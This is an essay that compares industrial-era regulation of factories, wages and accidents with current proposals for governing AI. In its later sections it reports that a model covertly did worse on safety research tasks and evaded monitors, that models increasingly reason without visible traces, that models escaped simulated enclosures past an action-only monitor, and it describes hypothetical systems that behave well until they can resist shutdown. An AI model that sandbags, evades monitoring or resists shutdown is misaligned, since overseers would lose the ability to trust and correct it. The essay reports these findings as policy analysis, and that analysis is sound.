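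These objections are strong against having officials pick technologies one by one, but much weaker against the tax proposal, because taxing clerks and software equally requires no forecast. There is also historical evidence that costs influence what engineers build, since machinery makers designed safer machines once accidents became expensive for employers. No government has yet tried the whole programme, so nobody knows how far this would hold for AI and jobs.

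### Two popes and the labour question

In May 2025 the newly elected Pope Leo XIV told his cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. A year later he issued an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, for the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (1891). An encyclical is a letter of papal teaching with no legal force, so the effects of *Rerum Novarum* are a useful guide to what one can achieve.

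In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII rejected the claim that any wage is fair if both sides agree to it. If labour were only personal, he reasoned, a man could accept any wage, or none. But labour is also necessary, because a poor man can live only by working, and he has a duty to stay alive. Wages must therefore be enough to support a "frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", whatever the two sides agree. In Leo's view, a worker who accepts less because no employer will offer more is a victim of force. This is close to the economists' point about bargaining power, though Leo argued from natural law.

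He wanted the state to act when a class of people suffered harm that "can in no other way be met or prevented", and to go no further than the remedy required. He thought working hours should depend on how exhausting the job was, with shorter days for miners, and that children should stay out of factories until their bodies and minds had developed. He preferred that associations or boards settle wages, hours and workshop hygiene, with the state called on only if needed. He considered forming associations a natural right, so governments could not simply forbid them.

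Other parts of the letter are much more conservative. Leo wanted the law to restrain agitators and to prevent strikes by removing their causes. He thought women were naturally suited to work at home, warned against heavy taxes and rejected socialism.

Britain and Germany had already passed many of the laws Leo favoured. *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* (2012) disputes the letter's reputation as the workers' charter, pointing out that British unions long predated it. Leo wrote none of it. An early draft by the Jesuit Matteo Liberatore called for a wage that would support a family, but Cardinal Tommaso Zigliara substituted a lower standard. Both men thought workers' associations should be mainly religious, and the pressure for separate Catholic unions may have weakened workers by dividing them. The article probably goes too far in denying that the letter helped inspire unions. The published text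 calls workingmen's unions the most important kind of association and accepts unions made up only of workers.

The papal letter *Rerum Novarum* had most of its influence later, through people who found it useful. *What Rerum Novarum Did and Did Not Do* (Drake, 2025) argues that it helped American unions win public recognition, because their leaders could tell Catholic workers that the pope supported fair wages. Business leaders used the same letter to discredit socialist demands, which made it harder for workers to gain power outside the workplace.

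John Ryan, an American priest who read the encyclical in 1894, became a leading advocate of a legal minimum wage. Massachusetts passed the first American law in 1912, and 15 more states had followed by 1923, according to *Monsignor John Ryan on the ethics and economics of minimum wage legislation* (Prasch, 2010). Legislators modelled these laws on those of Australia, New Zealand and England, and some never came into operation. In Australia, a 1907 judgment defined a fair wage as one that gave a worker "frugal comfort". The Catholic Weekly, an Australian church newspaper, credits the judgment and the encyclical together with shaping the country's labour policy.

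It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the letter. New Zealand and the Australian state of Victoria set up wage-fixing bodies in the 1890s, after strikes and campaigns against sweatshops. The letter probably mattered most by giving Catholics a reason to support unions and minimum wages without becoming socialists, and that effect took twenty years or more to show up in American law. *Magnifica Humanitas* is seven months old, so it is much too early to look for a similar one.

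### The case for waiting

Other writers see mainly gains in the same two centuries. Schlott (2026) takes history as a guide to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, and concludes that technology makes lives better. A good deal of evidence supports this. On Allen's figures, British real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900. Cheap natural gas cleared coal smoke from homes that the smoke laws had not reached, and a better way of making soda did much to clean the air of St Helens.

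R Street, a free-market think tank, makes a more detailed case for restraint. It compares two fictional Americans. Thomas Avery, born on a Georgia farm in 1865, dies in 1945 in a world of cars, electric light and wage labour. Mary Gonzalez, born in 1945, dies in 2025 in a world much like the one she grew up in. R Street thinks AI could bring changes as deep as those Avery lived through, but finds it has not yet done so, since most people's daily routines remain intact.

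R Street argues that the most important effects of a deep change tend to be indirect, so a government that acts early will probably regulate the wrong things. For example, in 2021 Congress held a hearing on how social media algorithms shape public debate. An informed person in 1995 would have understood every word of the hearing's title but struggled to see why the subject mattered. R Street therefore supported the ban on state AI laws that the House passed in spring 2025 and the Senate rejected.

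R Street's main example of successful restraint is the internet, which the American government regulated lightly in the 1990s. The American and eurozone economies were about the same size in the mid-1990s, and the American one is now nearly twice as large. R Street admits that the causes are complex. Population growth, exchange rates and energy prices also differed, so the effect of internet policy can't be isolated by comparing the two economies.

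R Street also cites the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which tried to hold down English wages after the Black Death had killed between 30 and 50 per cent of the population. The law failed and wages rose. This shows a government unable to restore the old order, but workers gained because they had become scarce, and few people expect AI to make them scarce. The history R Street recounts also includes governments taking on factory regulation, pensions and labour disputes in the industrial age, which supports waiting to regulate better than it supports permanently light regulation.

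Waiting can also do harm. Soda makers had Gossage's tower for 27 years before Parliament made them control their fumes. In 1926 an American government committee found no good grounds to ban leaded petrol, and the companies selling the lead then paid for most of the research. R Street recommends observing as well as waiting, but that requires somebody independent to collect the facts.

### Regulating effects instead of technology

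Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* takes a position between these two. It accepts that industrial capitalism needed new rules, and concludes from this history that rules should address a technology's effects. It argues that governments regulated railway fares and worker safety rather than tracks and switches. AI is a loose collection of techniques with thousands of uses, so trying to regulate the technology itself would be futile.

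A rule about effects does not go out of date when the technology changes. The Alkali Act of 1863 limited how much acid gas a works could release, whichever tower the owner built. Existing agencies can also apply such rules in the fields they know. For example, a medical regulator can judge whether a diagnostic system harms patients without needing to define AI.

The history is more mixed than Brookings suggests. Congress did regulate railway equipment in 1893, when it required automatic couplers and air brakes. It specified what the coupler had to do but left the design open. Inspectors tested steamboat boilers to prevent explosions. Governments banned white phosphorus and CFCs because nobody could control the harm once the product was on sale. Rules about effects worked best when officials could measure the harm, trace it to a firm and correct it before it became severe.

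The Brookings paper, from around 2020, assumed that thinking machines would not arrive soon, which made it easier to set aside the risks of the technology itself. It did note that AI was spreading faster than earlier inventions. The spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, which gave governments plenty of time to respond.

### What politicians are discussing

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick out 5,317 speeches about AI and work and record what response each speaker wanted. On 538 speeches that a person had also labelled, the model's judgement of relevance matched the person's 97.8 per cent of the time.

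| Response | Share of mentions | Closest industrial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting adoption and investment | 55.2% | None among the remedies |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Factory Acts, equipment laws, bans |
| Training | 20.6% | Schooling for half-timers |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Accident compensation, social insurance |

Politicians mostly talk about how to speed AI up. Even in discussions of regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative work, with 36.1 per cent of mentions. Algorithmic control of workers, probably the nearest modern equivalent of factory discipline, accounted for 13.0 per cent. Compensation came up only 125 times, and roughly a third of those mentions concerned shorter working hours.

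Parties differ more over what AI means for workers than over how often they discuss it. In speeches that took a view, the radical left described AI as a threat about nine times in ten, while conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity 80 to 86 per cent of the time. Social democrats, whose parties often grew out of the unions, split almost evenly but on balance favoured adoption. Governing parties were more enthusiastic than opposition parties.

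The lack of interest in compensation fits the industrial pattern, in which injured workers waited decades for insurance. Chueri and Törnberg think this could change if AI visibly displaces people. Their figures imply that AI and work took up only about 0.2 per cent of speeches in 2023 and 0.6 per cent in early 2026. The study leaves out speeches about AI that did not concern work, so it cannot show how often politicians discuss disasters or loss of control. Chueri and Törnberg also point out that speeches are not laws.

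### Union contracts

Unions have gone further than most parliaments in limiting how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. The contract that followed barred studios from counting AI as a writer or using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated, and could not make writers use AI. Actors struck the same year and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

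The AI clauses in screenwriters' union contracts resemble the union wage agreements that seem to have protected builders' pay when accident insurance arrived. The clauses let writers refuse some uses of the technology without requiring legislators to foresee every one. But a union has to detect a breach to enforce them, and nobody can reliably tell from a finished script whether a machine wrote the first draft. The clauses also cover only union members' work, and about nine in ten American workers don't belong to a union.

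Their effect on jobs and pay is unclear. Studios cut production after the strikes for reasons largely unrelated to AI, so a simple comparison of writers' incomes before and after 2023 would be misleading.

### Income protection and liability

Proposals for income protection range from longer unemployment benefits to a basic income for everyone. They have more experimental evidence behind them than most AI measures, although none of it concerns people displaced by AI. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports an American trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. The people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the others, a modest version of the moral hazard that worried Victorian poor-law reformers. The trial could not show what a permanent national scheme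 would do to wages or taxes.

Under liability law, a person harmed by AI has to prove what went wrong inside somebody else's operation, as injured workers did before workers' compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and allows courts to presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 to make AI systems subject to product liability.

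The European rules are more like the laws that weakened employers' defences before 1911 than like workers' compensation, since victims still have to sue and nobody receives a fixed benefit. They take effect only this month, so there is no evidence yet on how they work. Factory owners bought guards when they paid for each injury themselves, which suggests liability could work for common, traceable harms. Liability is much less useful for rare disasters whose cost would exceed what any firm could pay.

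### Reporting and inspection

In September 2025 California passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish their safety plans, and the law protects employees who report serious risks. It took effect in January 2026.

The closest industrial counterpart to California's AI law is the Interstate Commerce Commission's published count of railway accidents, which helped campaigners win a law requiring automatic couplers. California's law gives officials information but does not give inspectors the right to enter companies' premises, as Britain's factory inspectors could from 1833. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Under its 2024 timetable, officials could demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test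 the models and impose fines from August 2026.

Neither regime has run long enough for anyone to measure its effect on harm, and the number of reports will be a poor guide to it. After Germany began to compensate injured workers, reported accidents rose while serious injuries fell. A rise in AI incident reports could likewise mean that firms are becoming more careless or that they are reporting incidents more honestly.

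### Bans

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department of AI. The bill has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists.

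Bans on white phosphorus matches are an encouraging precedent, since phossy jaw died out among match workers where governments enforced them. But an inspector could test a match from any shop, and manufacturers had a safe compound that did the same job. To enforce the proposed ban on superintelligence, officials would have to decide whether a system had a forbidden ability, perhaps before its developer knew. Data centres are much easier to find, as chimney smoke was, but stopping their construction would also hold back harmless uses of AI.

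A country that bans a technology on its own may only lose business to others. The Berne Convention on matches and the Montreal Protocol reduced this risk by closing their members' markets to the banned products. An American ban on advanced AI would lack this protection against foreign developers unless other countries joined the ban or agreed not to buy what it prohibited.

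## Where AI differs from the industrial cases

Proposals that borrow from the factory age depend on AI sharing four conditions that helped the law eventually address the harms of factories. Parliament had decades in which to fail and try again. Mill owners needed their workers, so workers could put pressure on them by striking. Engineers had often built a remedy before any law required it. No accident was so bad that people could not learn from it. AI may differ on all four points, although the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

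### Speed

Parliament first limited hours in the mills in 1802, but it did not appoint paid inspectors until 1833 or settle on a working day that owners could not easily evade until 1850. Even the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and giving the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every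 3.6 months.

Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law on AI and set up an inspectorate. Two years is between six and seven doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase. If the trend held, a law drafted for systems that can do 27 hours of work would apply to systems that can do 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. By the time Britain had its first factory inspectors, the machines were bigger and faster than those Parliament had in mind in 1802, but they still made yarn and cloth.

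AI has also begun to speed up its own development. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Legislators have to take this estimate largely on trust, whereas the railway accident counts of the 1890s were public.

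The doubling time has held up fairly well under checking. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part, since today's best models are far beyond 30 minutes.

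The trend's implications for ordinary work are less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, an extrapolation to September 2026 gave a length of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. Real work is messier than a test with a checkable answer, and METR's newer tasks also suggest a gap between the two. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

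In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of AI development matters much less than it seems. They treat inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products as separate processes, each with its own speed limit. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to respond.

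The argument that AI is a normal technology does not depend on AI progress slowing down, so METR's figures cannot refute it. Adoption figures are a better test. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that people can have access to a tool without using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

Figures from 2026 partly support them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet had at comparable stages, and cites a Pew survey in which 31 per cent of adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. Work has changed less. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent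 used it daily. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December.

Adoption also varies between fields. Most software developers took up coding assistants within one to four years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years to reach wide use. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI a "rounding error" in everyday life and thinks the full change could take a century. AI has spread quickly by historical standards, but much more slowly than its abilities have grown.

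Slow adoption gives the law time to deal with harms that need wide use, such as job losses. It helps much less with a harm that a few users or a single laboratory could cause. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they move too easily from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is like earlier technologies. Highly capable AI might also remove some barriers to its own adoption, for example by learning on the job and adapting to each workplace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that settling this may require observing systems far more capable than today's.

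Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself without much human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says their framework holds until some such break with the past. He doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work, because the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory. METR's estimate of a doubled pace suggests that AI has gone some way towards improving itself, but people still run the research.

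### Bargaining power

A strike hurts a mill owner because it stops his machines. If software could run the machines without workers, a strike would cost him nothing, and he would have no reason to negotiate. The same worry applies to the right to vote, which elites extended partly because they feared workers they could not do without.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI becomes cheaper and better at these roles, competition pushes each firm and government to use it in place of people, even if nobody wants the overall result. Institutions that no longer need people then have less reason to serve them.

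When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to resist losing it in another. Companies that earn their profits with few workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying, and a government that collects most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way without any AI system rebelling or any single moment of crisis.

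Industrial history supports part of this argument. Unions did best when workers were scarce, as in the First World War, and the ruined handloom weavers had almost no power. But people have also gained from voting without threatening to strike. Britain began paying pensions in 1909 to people over 70, whose labour employers hardly needed, and American states spent more on public health once women could vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one even though oil supplies much of the state's income.

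Votes are not a secure substitute for labour, however. Southern US states kept most Black citizens from voting for decades while depending heavily on their work. The vote protects people only if those in power respect it, and it is hard to know how much of that respect depends on needing the voters for other things.

Another reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people with reliable AI systems could use them to protect their own interests, for instance by spotting harmful policies and organising against them. Governments could also tax the profits from AI and share them out. Both answers require AI that does what ordinary citizens ask of it, and are easier to arrange before people lose influence. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument's premise. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

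Findings from 2026 differ on whether AI has already reduced employment among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

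The Canadian study also found that youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Firms often stop hiring beginners first in any slowdown, so part of the fall in exposed jobs may have nothing to do with AI. The American gap is still large enough to take seriously. But none of these findings suggests that employers can do without workers in general, so a strike can still hurt an employer. Unions won limits on AI in film and television writing while studios still needed writers.

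### Could job losses force a ban?

Job losses could also give people a reason to stop AI. The essay *AI Policy & Labor Politics* argues that jobs could come to dominate the politics of AI because voters notice when they or their friends lose work, while the risk of a future catastrophe is hard to see. Politicians are also used to promising to protect jobs.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred propose that, to prevent a catastrophe, people worried about AI should use the anger over lost jobs to win an enforceable international ban on research into the most advanced systems. Unions have members in many countries, and small businesses and employers' groups might join them. Mass unemployment is also harder to dismiss as a technical glitch than a single accident is.

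Sterri and Skjelbred think workers will unite only if automation comes as a sudden shock, because people who lose their jobs gradually may blame themselves for not retraining. In the short run, their strategy might therefore mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften the shock, such as a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They concede that this is ethically dubious, and that rapid unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

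Sterri and Skjelbred reply that firms already have wide permission to replace workers with machines, so allowing automation is more acceptable than allowing deadly accidents. Another objection is that dangerous systems may appear before AI has replaced many workers, since it is easier to build a capable model than to put it to use across the economy. They answer that investors will demand profitable products along the way. That is plausible, but products can be very profitable long before they cause mass unemployment.

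The record of earlier protests against machinery is not encouraging either. Sterri and Skjelbred cite the Luddites as an example of how losing work can radicalise people, but the Luddites won none of their demands. The government sent soldiers against them, as it later did against the Captain Swing rioters. Modern workers can vote, which improves their chances. But by the time automation is widespread enough to unite them, strikes may be much less effective, and a ban would need the agreement of countries that expect to gain from AI.

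### Whether a remedy exists

Congress could require automatic couplers because the railways already had a working design. For the AI harms that worry people most, the nearest equivalent is AI alignment, and no reliable method is available yet.

In 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, found that training models on ethical advice or on the company's stated principles made them behave better in situations very different from those in the training data. But in December Jack Lindsey, who studies how Anthropic's models work internally, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and may change behaviour only in narrow contexts.

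Monitoring is also imperfect. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes a model that did worse work when a task was framed as safety research and did not disclose this. The company's monitors mostly failed to detect it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning that people can check. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

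The air brake is perhaps a closer comparison for AI alignment than the coupler. Its main fault appeared only on long freight trains, after it had worked well on short passenger trains. Alignment methods that work on today's AI systems may likewise have faults that appear only in more capable systems. A law requiring every developer to use today's methods could lead people to mistake a partial remedy for a complete one.

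A law requiring models to be aligned would also be hard to enforce. An inspector could see whether a freight car had a coupler, but nobody can look at a model and see whether it is aligned. Tests give some evidence, though they can miss behaviour that appears only in certain situations. Alignment also fails Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that people should be able to judge a fix by fairly uncontroversial criteria, because researchers still disagree about how to measure alignment.

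A government can do more than require an existing device. It can pay for research, as the American government did with the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments. It can create demand for a remedy that nobody sells yet, as the Montreal Protocol did for some CFC substitutes. It can also hold a technology back until a remedy exists, which is the idea behind the proposed pauses in AI development.

Alignment research takes time, and AI may speed up the development of more capable systems more than it speeds up alignment. So far AI has improved fastest at tasks that a computer can check automatically. Much alignment research, however, depends on judging whether an experiment measures the right thing. The models METR evaluated failed to design useful tests, which suggests that they are still weak at this.

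Forcing firms to find a remedy works best when officials can tell whether the firms have succeeded. The Montreal Protocol limited quantities of known chemicals, but in St Helens, years of pressure on soda makers to recover sulphur achieved little because nobody had a cheap and reliable method. A government could more easily require AI developers to do things it can check, such as reporting incidents or letting outsiders test their models. These measures would make alignment failures easier to notice but would not prevent them.

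A pause in AI development helps only if researchers use the time well. It would also delay any benefits of AI, and developers in other countries might carry on.

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether alignment is the remedy society needs. In their guide, they argue that people can control AI without aligning it, that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that it requires no scientific breakthrough. Many limits on an AI system lie outside it, such as what it may access, what it may do without a person's approval, and what the law punishes. A machine guard similarly protects a worker's hand without changing how the gear turns. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan treat alignment as one defence among several and call for much more attention to resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

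This is a good argument for layers of protection, including a large role for law and institutions while alignment remains unreliable. The claim that control is easy is less convincing. When the UK AI Security Institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The enclosures were weak by design, so this does not show that good ones fail, but it suggests that safeguards adequate for one generation of models may not be adequate for the next.

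Resilience also needs funding. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposes restricting which models companies may release and recommends investing in resilience instead. But it acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest.

### Accidents that nobody can recover from

Industrial societies usually learned from accidents. Congress replaced its weak steamboat law after boilers kept exploding, and the London smog led to Britain's Clean Air Act. This was a cruel way to learn, because people died before lawmakers acted and more died while the first laws failed. But it worked fairly well, because each disaster left most of society intact and able to do better.

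If a law failed to prevent an accident that ended people's ability to respond, nobody could revise it afterward. Examples of such an accident might be an AI system that copies itself widely and that nobody can shut down, or an engineered pandemic that kills most of the population.

Years without an irrecoverable accident would also give little reassurance. If the chance of one were 2 per cent a year, ten years would pass without one about 82 per cent of the time, and people might reasonably conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Yet the chance of an accident within 35 years would be about even. Even if the risk were as high as 26 per cent a year, ten years would pass safely about one time in twenty. Accident insurers had a similar problem with small workshops, but they could pool the records of thousands of them, whereas there is only one world to observe.

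Smaller accidents might provide a warning first. Sterri and Skjelbred discuss a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to use AI accidents to win support for a ban, and even to prevent fewer accidents, because preventing small ones may leave the public complacent. Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to let people come to serious harm for an uncertain long-term goal.

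They also doubt that it would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a fault they can fix, and a very large one might come too late. There may be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop anyone from interfering. Industrial disasters did not always lead to good laws, even when nobody disputed what had happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an irrecoverable accident is likely. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent, and they reject scenarios in which AI becomes vastly more powerful very quickly. They argue that if AI enters the economy gradually, people will meet its failures on a small scale and fix them before they become disasters. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, whose main harms would be familiar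 ones such as inequality.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that societies eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, including the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody would be left to compile it if one of those upheavals had destroyed civilisation. Makrehchi does not treat it as proof that AI is safe. He compares AI to nuclear technology because some AI failures could be irreversible, and he recommends releasing powerful systems in stages and keeping the means to switch them off.

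He also proposes warning signs that AI is breaking with the historical pattern. One would be harm growing faster than oversight, and another would be AI systems improving their own training without human supervision. Evidence from METR and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that AI is moving towards both, though it has not clearly reached either.

Governments have sometimes acted without waiting for the worst to happen. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole. They have managed nuclear weapons through deterrence, treaties and fear of what one war would do, rather than through trial and error. In both cases, people understood the possible harm well enough to agree on limits, and the limits applied to things governments could count. People disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable disaster, which makes a similar agreement harder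 to reach.

Researchers can also cause small accidents on purpose and learn from them, as the Franklin Institute did with boilers in a quarry. Experiments in which AI models try to escape from simulated enclosures work the same way. But a boiler bursts at the same pressure in a quarry as on a river, whereas a good test result may not show how an AI model will behave in use. OpenAI's model, for example, performed worse when a task looked like safety research.
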